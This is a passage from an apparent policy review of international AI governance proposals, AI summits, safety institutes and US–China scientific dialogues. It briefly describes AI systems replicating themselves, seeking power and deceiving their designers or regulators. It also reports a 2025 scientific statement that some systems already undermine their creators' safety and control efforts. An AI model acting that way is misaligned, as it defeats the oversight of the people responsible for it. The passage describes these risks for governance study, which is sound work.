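Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, doubted that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, so the countries with the most advanced weapons do not face the same checks. An AI agency would have to start with the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, and both would have to agree to inspections. They have less in common than the nuclear powers, which shared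 an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, and each might use inspections to learn how the other's companies train their models. Referring violations to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, would be slow and political.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, inspired several proposals for a shared AI laboratory. Ho and colleagues discussed a version that would do only safety research. The laboratory's members would supply computing power and leading researchers, and developers would have to give it access to their models. Ho and colleagues cautioned that companies might refuse access and that safety researchers might do more good inside the companies.

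Other designers wanted the laboratory to be the only place where anyone could build the most powerful models. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023, and Tolga Bilge included a Joint AI Safety Laboratory in a draft treaty. The reasoning is that developers cut corners on safety because they fear a competitor will release first, and that a laboratory without competitors would not face this pressure.

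CERN did not need a monopoly, so physicists elsewhere remained free to build accelerators, and no company lost a market because of it. But an exclusive AI laboratory would work only if every country with enough chips stopped its own companies from competing, so the United States and China would again be indispensable. A laboratory that builds models too dangerous for anyone else to build would also have to guard its results, whereas CERN publishes its own.

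### A framework convention

A framework convention splits a difficult negotiation into parts. Countries first sign a general treaty with a shared objective and a procedure for further talks. They then negotiate protocols that set specific duties, and each country decides which to join. Governments used this approach for climate change. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed the same for AI. It listed nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and recommended that governments begin with public safety.

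The safety protocol would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world:

| Global risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions; each country decides for itself |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence under common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may build it until adequate controls exist |

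A political council would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk each kind of system poses. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A small group of countries could start the protocol, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues wanted it to cover every country eventually, because a country outside it could build what the members had banned.

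The council might look to nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate this from how often pumps and valves fail. No comparable method exists for AI models, and until one does, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators use the most cautious reasonable estimate. If some experts thought a planned model harmless and others saw a 1% chance of catastrophe, regulators would act on the 1%. While experts disagree as widely as they do now, this rule could send a great many models to the joint laboratory or ban them.

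The climate precedent is also limited because countries can count emissions in tonnes and the harm builds up over decades. That slow pace left time to add to a vague first treaty. The climate convention came into force in 1994, and its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect in 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues thought that AI could become dangerous on a global scale within a few years, so they wanted governments to negotiate the safety protocol without delay.

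### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues looked for a design that would keep foreign inspectors away from companies' secrets. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee airlines. Their twelve authors came mostly from universities and policy labs, though two worked at Microsoft. The scheme covers only civilian AI, because the authors expected military arms control to take longer. It would work as follows:

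1. The organisation writes minimum standards for national regulation, in consultation with companies and regulators.
2. A country passes laws that meet them. In the authors' example, a developer needs a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations), and another for itself as a company. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips also need one, and may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.
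3. A national agency checks the companies. A country that cannot afford such an agency can ask the organisation to do the monitoring, but has to punish violations itself.
4. The organisation examines the country's laws and how well it enforces them, and certifies the country if both meet the standards.
5. Certified countries refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling chips and other inputs to those countries.

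The import ban puts more pressure on outsiders as more countries adopt it. Suppose a country exports $10 billion of AI products a year and would have to spend $1 billion a year to meet the standards. If certified countries buy 5% of those exports, staying out costs it $500 million a year in sales, and it has no commercial reason to join. If they buy 40%, staying out costs it $4 billion. The first members are worst off, because they give up foreign products while the pressure on others is still weak. Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of countries might have to start anyway.

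A stricter version makes enforcing the trade limits a condition of certification. Countries are usually reluctant to punish one that breaks an agreement, because they lose trade and goodwill by doing so and each would rather leave it to the others. Here, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so members would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a country, rather than to punish it. However, fewer countries would be willing to sign at the start, and if a large market left, the rest might fall back on the weaker version or give up.

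Even the weaker version needs the largest markets to take part. Most leading models come from the United States, so if it stayed out, certified countries would have to do without American AI or abandon the import ban. Border enforcement is also harder than in aviation or shipping. Port officials can detain an unsafe ship, but a model reaches its users over the internet, and a finished product may not show which model helped design it. The paper acknowledged that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

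They cited the Financial Action Task Force, which grades countries' rules against money laundering, as evidence that such schemes can work. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries that complied with its recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. But the authors conceded that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. In terms of the steps of influence, the task force changed decisions, but its effect on conduct is uncertain.

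Under the scheme, some secrets would leave the country that holds them. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, the licensing limit should drop from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations, but the company would not want an international body to know why. Trager and colleagues suggested that a government could recommend a new limit without giving its reasons, much as intelligence services pass information to the IAEA without revealing their sources. They admitted that other countries would find such a recommendation less persuasive.

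### Chips as the reward for joining

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also wanted to use trade to make countries join, but focused on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combined four institutions. National regulators would require risk assessments and security measures for the largest training runs. An international agency would align and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Finally, the United States, its allies and their companies would merge their largest training runs into a joint project.

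The chips agreement borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they forgo nuclear weapons. Belfield thought chips would be easier to control than nuclear supplies. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Training runs were also getting so large that few companies could afford them. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

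Belfield's plan could begin with far fewer countries than CIGI's, because the United States and its allies control the chip supply. But it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project, and by then China would have had reason for years to build its own chip supply. The nuclear comparison also depends on developers continuing to need as many chips, but Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. Belfield accepted that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

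### A treaty that could pause development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviewed these and other proposals and drafted one of its own. Scholefield and Barten worked for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival. The paper called its proposal a conditional AI safety treaty because developers could continue training a model above a compute threshold only as long as auditors found the risk acceptable.

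National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models at intervals during training. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation they use, and inspectors would monitor the supply of chips. Scholefield and colleagues wanted the treaty to cover military as well as civilian models, and said it would need both the United States and China. Unlike CIGI's proposal, theirs did not exempt an international laboratory, so a joint project that failed an audit would also have to pause.

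Where to put the threshold is still in dispute. Miotti and Akash Wasil, Bilge and the campaign group PauseAI all wanted international controls to start lower than American law did:

| Text | Operations used in training | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory may build; a complete ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
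| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | National licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Oversight by an international agency |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| President Biden's executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Duty to report to the government |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, exceeded the lowest of these thresholds by a factor of about 20,000 but would not have reached the American one. Governments adopted the idea of a compute threshold but set it high enough that it affected few or no existing models.

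The treaty's main difficulty is the audits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model may fail a test because the tester prompted it badly, and nobody can list in advance every way a model could do harm. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with a declared quantity, but an AI auditor who orders a pause would have to defend a judgement that other experts might reject, against a company that has already spent heavily on the training run.

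Some researchers think that all such treaties are premature. In two 2024 papers discussed by Scholefield and colleagues, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, and separately Huw Roberts and others, expected rivalry between the United States and China to block binding agreements for now. Both groups recommended strengthening existing forums, voluntary standards and declarations. The results of the summits so far are consistent with their expectation.

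### What the summits agreed

Trager and colleagues had hoped that the first summit would start a process for governments to settle the structure of a civilian AI regime within six months, even if they wrote the standards later. Britain hosted the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, but set no timetable for a new organisation.

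At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised to work together on common thresholds for severe AI risks and to launch a network of AI safety institutes. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The promise on thresholds came closest to what the treaty designers wanted, because it meant defining when a model becomes too dangerous, but the next summit produced no such thresholds.

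France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China and India, backed a non-binding declaration that called for "ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) quotes the New Delhi declaration's statement that "AI's promise is best realised only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Among the 2023 proposals, this goal is closest to that of the body Ho and colleagues suggested for spreading access to AI, but the leaders did not create such a body.

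### Why Paris turned away from safety

One explanation is American opposition. Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan* cites a Financial Times report that the United States feared excessive regulation and objected to the declaration's multilateral language. Vice President JD Vance criticised regulation as "overly precautionary" and promised that the most powerful systems would be built in America.

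Another account puts more weight on the hosts. In this account, European leaders wanted the summit to show that they could compete, and warnings about catastrophic risk did not fit that aim. France had chosen the word "action" before the Trump administration took office. At the time of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission said it would raise €200 billion across the EU.

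The British refusal fits neither account well. British representatives reportedly said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions of national security. If that was the real reason, Britain found the declaration too weak, at least on security. It may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington. Days later, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that it was still concerned about the most serious risks but now preferred to treat them as threats from criminals and hostile states.

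France set the agenda months before Vance spoke, which favours the second explanation for it. American opposition better explains why the United States, which has the most advanced developers, did not sign the declaration. Even a summit devoted to safety would have struggled to agree on thresholds without the United States.

### From safety institutes to measurement

The institutes did some practical work together. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Belfield counted ten countries and the EU's AI Office in the institutes' network that year. China was not a member, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

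Belfield had imagined his international agency growing out of this network. The institutes would run their first evaluations and develop the network, the summits would then agree on safeguards, and the network would finally monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. The institutes did run evaluations and develop the network, but the summits never agreed on binding safeguards, so the institutes had no compliance to monitor.

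In 2025 the American institute also became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and at the end of that year the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes work that governments can share without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The change was a step away from the conditional treaty, which would give the institutes the power to trigger a pause.

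### The shared report and the UN panel

The scientific report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley has outlasted the summits' focus on safety. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025, because models change too quickly for a yearly report to stay current.

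Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Researchers write the chapters. The countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate members of the advisory panel. The panel and outside reviewers such as GovAI comment on the drafts, but the writers have the final say. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Without such approval, the writers do not have to negotiate every sentence, but a government can more easily ignore the text.

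The report's mandate is to summarise evidence, so it makes no policy recommendations. Countries that disagree about licensing, open models or export controls can all support a description of what current systems do. Recommending one of these policies would require a political choice about how to weigh safety against growth or national power, and the report could lose sponsors who choose differently. Individual writers can still make recommendations elsewhere. For example, Stephen Clare, the second-named author of the 2026 edition, is also a lead author of CIGI's framework convention. The *Singapore Consensus* draws on some of the same community.

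In 2024, UN members promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the panel, with 40 expert members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel covers only non-military AI and, like Bengio's team, may not prescribe policies.

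Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis had earlier recommended several complementary reports. They wanted the UN's to cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries would take an interest. The UN panel and Bengio's report roughly follow this division. Every UN member has a voice in the panel's mandate, including countries that never attended a summit. Bengio's report has a narrower subject and can go into more technical detail. Neither the panel nor the body behind Bengio's report can require a developer to hand over data.

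### A European laboratory with another purpose

On 2 December 2026, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris, with support from the European Commission. It will create a non-profit laboratory that uses shared public computers, which at first sight resembles the joint laboratory policy researchers had proposed.

The launch partners expect the first phase to mobilise more than €1 billion. According to Libnanews, private partners, including the American chip company AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million in money, computing time and engineering help over five years. The seven governments are considering whether to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. A consortium of states would own the laboratory, which would choose its own projects. Its planned subjects include models that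 predict how the physical world changes, new training methods and tools for scientific research.

The governments want European researchers to have resources that only large companies can now afford. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* quotes Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, saying that the next breakthroughs must happen in Europe, not just be applied there. At the same summit, Macron said that Europeans could win the race and wanted to win it, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. The joint laboratory in CIGI's plan was meant to end such a race by taking the riskiest work away from competing companies and countries. The European laboratory adds another competitor and does not restrict what anyone else trains.

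Its size also suggests a different purpose. A hundred million processor-hours a year equals about 11,400 processors running continuously, roughly a thousandth of what Belfield thought a frontier training run might need by 2030. The founders have not yet decided how to license the laboratory's results, but they favour open science, and a laboratory with exclusive rights to dangerous models could not work so openly.

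The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, which appears to cover the same project under an earlier name, calls for a clear mission, appropriate security and leaders with both technical and political skills. Security could matter more than the published plans suggest, because MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists AI agents among the early research priorities.

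### How far the idea of a panel got

The scientific panel came closest to adoption of all the designs, so it is the best one to test against the steps of influence. Ho and colleagues published their version in July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit. Bengio co-wrote it, and the British government then chose him to lead the report. An expert who had argued for a scientific body thus came to run one, much as one would expect from Haas's account of epistemic communities.

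That does not show that British officials used the paper. The Bletchley Declaration cites no research, and Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, was an obvious candidate even without the paper. The astronomer Martin Rees and two co-authors had already urged the G20 in March 2023 to set up a panel on technological change, so the idea was not new.

The decisions partly match the proposal. Ho and colleagues wanted an intergovernmental commission, whereas the Bletchley report began as a British project with international advisers. The UN panel is closer in form, but it came two years later, after many others had asked for something similar. The paper was part of a body of advice that made a panel look like the natural choice, but it is hard to claim more influence for it than that.

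The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, a few weeks before leaders met in Paris for the AI summit. It was the most thorough account of AI risks that governments had commissioned, but the leaders spent the summit announcing investments.

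## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western researchers, 2019 to 2026

While governments negotiated declarations at the summits, researchers from China and the West met in Track II talks. The organisers hope that participants will work out what both sides could accept and then take it to officials at home, as the Pugwash scientists did with their black boxes.

In 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began one series of dialogues on military AI. John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. Topics included which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely people should supervise such weapons.

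In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites this as a case where rivals had to act together to reduce a risk. The agreement was close to the subject of the unofficial dialogues, but both governments had their own military reasons for it, so it is weak evidence that the dialogues had an effect.

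### How a dialogue works

Fu Ying later joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first focused on the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua and a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Such prestige helps attract other participants and makes it harder for a ministry to refuse a meeting.

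The Safe AI Forum, a small non-profit, organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. It started as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation, which announced the forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own account, states that the forum takes no money from companies developing AI.

Most participants are computer scientists, but the organisers also invite governance researchers, company staff and a few people close to government, which brings the talks close to Track 1.5. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing statement. An executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two staff members of the China Academy of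 Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, among the Shanghai signatories.

The scientists invited to the 2023 meeting declared that AI might threaten humanity's existence, a view that many of their colleagues reject. Agreement across borders among people who already share this worry doesn't show that sceptics in either country would agree.

Track II talks usually follow the Chatham House Rule or a similar rule, so a professor can criticise his own government's regulations without being publicly identified. Participants also have to avoid discussing secrets. A 2024 paper by Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of IAPS covers the topics that people can safely discuss in such talks, including the lessons individual countries have learned from regulating AI.

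In Beijing the scientists spent the first day comparing research and possible regulations, and turned the discussion into a joint text. Each signatory has to accept the whole text, so one firm objection can remove a sentence. The organisers publish every statement in English and Chinese, which creates another chance for misunderstanding. The London statement of 2026 appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society"). The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the official Chinese translation. In the English text, the signatories also ask states to "commit to prevention efforts", while in the Chinese they ask for a commitment to *joint* efforts, which is a larger request.

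After drafting, the scientists hold briefings. On the second day in Beijing, they presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice the scientists met a group of policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and in Shanghai they again briefed senior Chinese officials. The organisers also keep in touch between meetings. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a March 2026 visit to Yao's college by a delegation led by Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum.

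### The five statements

The four conveners signed all five statements. The other signatories varied.

| Meeting | Dates | Other signatories include | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Dawn Song, Max Tegmark, Zeng Yi | Register powerful models; audit developers; shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Adopt five red lines; make access to markets depend on compliance |
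| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Hinton, Robinson, Tang Jie | Prepare for emergencies; require proof of safety; fund research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Test and monitor advanced models; agree on red lines that can be verified; design systems to be safe from the start |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Researchers and governance experts | Prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

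These are recommendations to governments and developers. The signatories themselves promised almost nothing, except in Beijing, where they agreed to extend the list of red lines at later meetings.

The Ditchley statement had 19 signatories, four of them from Chinese institutions, according to the list in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down along with all its copies, but the scientists had not yet defined the red lines.

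They did this five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that should not happen:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- **Power seeking.** A system acts to increase its power and influence unduly.
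- **Help with weapons.** A system substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- **Cyberattacks.** A system can autonomously carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** A system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross one of the other lines.

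Three of the lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, concern what a system is *able* to do. A regulator could in principle test for these abilities before release. The line on power seeking concerns behaviour, so someone has to watch the system in use. A country that banned the act of autonomous replication but permitted models capable of it would fall short of the Beijing text. The signatories also did not define "unduly" or say how much help with a weapon is "substantial", which leaves room for argument.

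The scientists wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also wanted each country to adopt the same minimum rules, with an international audit to check compliance. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Trager, who signed the Beijing statement, and his colleagues had proposed a certification scheme with a similar penalty the year before.

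In Venice, the participants sought concrete proposals to prevent breaches of the Beijing red lines, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before training continued.

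The researchers accepted that tests alone give only a coarse picture of a model. This increased the burden on developers, since nobody yet knew how to write a safety case for a very advanced system. The funding request became vaguer. Instead of a third of research budgets, the researchers now asked for international funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. They did not change the list of red lines, despite the promise in Beijing.

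In 2023, the signatories described escape from human control as a risk of future systems. At the Shanghai meeting, they wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They also asked for red lines that others could verify and an international body to coordinate standards.

The London participants narrowed the subject to attacks by people. They predicted that, within a year, individuals and groups with very little capacity would have some means of cyberattack that only states used to have. They said governments and developers should therefore agree on levels of ability that trigger testing and delay a release, and put them in a "legal compact", because voluntary promises were not enough. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the risks ahead. Unlike the first three statements, the London text names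 the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The focus probably changed partly because models had become better at hacking, which the statement describes at length. Politics may also have helped, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants criminals to shut down its hospitals, and both can oppose this without first agreeing on what each may build. An agreement on loss of control, by contrast, would require both to accept limits on their own developers.

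A sceptic can object that the signatories gave up nothing by signing any of the five texts. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, joined the Beijing call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety but did not pledge that Zhipu would do so. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, but an employee's signature does not bind the company. The defence is that people sign undemanding texts early, and that governments can use the wording later if they decide to negotiate. This defence is reasonable for the first statement but weaker for the fifth. The London prediction does put the scientists' reputations at some risk, because anyone can check it in April 2027.

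### Concordia AI and the Singapore Consensus

Statements come out about once a year. Between them, many English-speaking researchers rely on Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation founded by Brian Tse, to follow what China is doing. It explains Chinese policy in English and brings foreign and Chinese researchers together. Kwan Yee Ng, who has worked there, helped write the international scientific report that Bengio chairs. Tse signed the Shanghai statement.

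Concordia AI held its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) then told foreign readers that China had published a global action plan for AI governance and proposed an international cooperation organisation. It added that nobody knew how the plan would be carried out and that the details of the organisation were vague. It also reported on the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

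Such reporting is evidence against a common argument in Washington that restraint is pointless because nobody in China takes the risks seriously. But an intermediary needs good relations in both countries to keep its access, so it is unlikely to publish the harshest criticism of either. The conference speeches it translates also don't have the force of regulation.

Singapore is a convenient meeting place because its government is on good terms with both China and the United States. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of researchers from several countries, including those two. The conference produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. The text divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring them and intervening after release. The 2026 edition is by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, whose director, Kwok-Yan Lam, had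 signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

Unlike the five statements, the consensus is addressed mainly to researchers. Like Bengio's report, it avoids policy disputes, but it leaves open which of its topics the two countries could work on together without either harming its own security.

### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and 21 co-authors took up this problem. The group includes Bengio, Trager and two members of the Safe AI Forum, but nobody from a Chinese institution, so it had to work out China's concerns without China's participation.

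They first define three terms that diplomats often mix up. *Coordination* means that parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately, as when ministers in Seoul affirmed a shared intention to guide AI for good. *Collaboration* means that parties pursue a goal jointly, as when the American and British safety institutes tested a model together. *Cooperation* covers both. By these definitions, a government that adopted the Beijing red lines on its own would be coordinating with others that did the same.

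Rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the bombs worked. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see. Rivals have also shared the cost of projects such as the International Space Station.

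American and Chinese scientists already work together a good deal. Since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign co-author at all. Universities and companies have rules for such contacts, including checks on a partner's military links. Bucknall and colleagues found that these rules rarely deal with the specific technology, and proposed four risks to consider for AI safety:

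1. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, including harmful ones.
2. It might help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
4. It might give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in shared software.

The first risk is a well-known objection to safety research in general. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. This makes models follow instructions more reliably, but also makes them more useful and so more attractive to deploy. A country that shared such a method to improve safety could end up improving its rival's products.

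Bucknall and colleagues then compared four areas of research. One is verification, which means checking claims about a system, such as how much computation a developer used to train it. The others are protocols (agreed procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared software and computers), and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
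|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are best suited to cooperation because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two countries could agree on what counts as an "AI incident", and on who should be told about one, without giving each other access to their models. They could also agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own defences secret. The danger is that states and companies may use international standards to favour their own products, as some have before, although Bucknall and colleagues regard this as the exception among Chinese participants.

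Verification is nearly as suitable for cooperation. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used does not improve the next model. The parties can also restrict the checks to facts they have agreed to disclose, as members of the Open Skies Treaty did by limiting the sensors on observation aircraft. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how its owner protects it, and a partner might build a flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

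The shared computers in the infrastructure category are riskier because a machine bought for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model, but partners who use the same machine have a better chance of noticing this.

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the study does not compare the benefits of cooperation in the four areas. Protocols may be safe to share partly because they reveal so little. A common definition of an incident would be useful, but it would not stop anybody from training a dangerous model. The case for cooperating on verification is stronger, because any agreement to limit AI would depend on it.

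### Testing for weapons-related capabilities

Finding out whether a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon looks like a natural subject for cooperation between American and Chinese government testers, because both countries would like to keep such a model away from terrorists.

The first risk is small, because a test measures ability without improving it. But developers often aim for high scores on well-known tests, which nobody should do when the test measures a dangerous skill.

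Helping a rival is a greater concern. To find the most a model can do, testers try different ways to get better answers from it. At one time, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. A rival that learned a new technique like this could use it in its own models, whatever their purpose. A weapons programme could also use a precise score to check whether its model was improving.

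The main obstacle is the third risk. To write a good test, the experts must know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and their questions would reveal those steps. Testing for cyberattacks raises the same problem, because realistic targets may show where a country's own networks are weak. Joint testing also creates the fourth risk, because one side must give the other access to its model or testing systems. Bucknall and colleagues think, however, that a partner that misused this access would probably be detected.

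They therefore favour sharing the less sensitive parts. The two countries could study how to tell whether a model has already seen the test questions during training, or build common testing software, without sharing the dangerous questions. For example, each country could set a laboratory task for 50 volunteers with the model and another 50 with only the internet. If 20 volunteers with the model succeeded and 10 without it, the country would report that the model had doubled the success rate, but would not reveal the task. The result would be useful to the other government, but it could not tell whether the task had been hard enough or whether the numbers were true.

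The London statement follows a similar division of labour. Its signatories asked the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to test models for cyberattack and biological capabilities and to share information about threats, but did not ask them to test each other's models.

Dong Ting is more hopeful about checking such claims. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by the Tsinghua centre that took part in the Brookings talks, Dong argues that scientists from several countries can work out independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Early experiments with secure testing environments, which keep the test data private, support this for some kinds of test. Dong concedes that politics will still affect where the red lines go and where the test data come from.

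### Who hears the scientists

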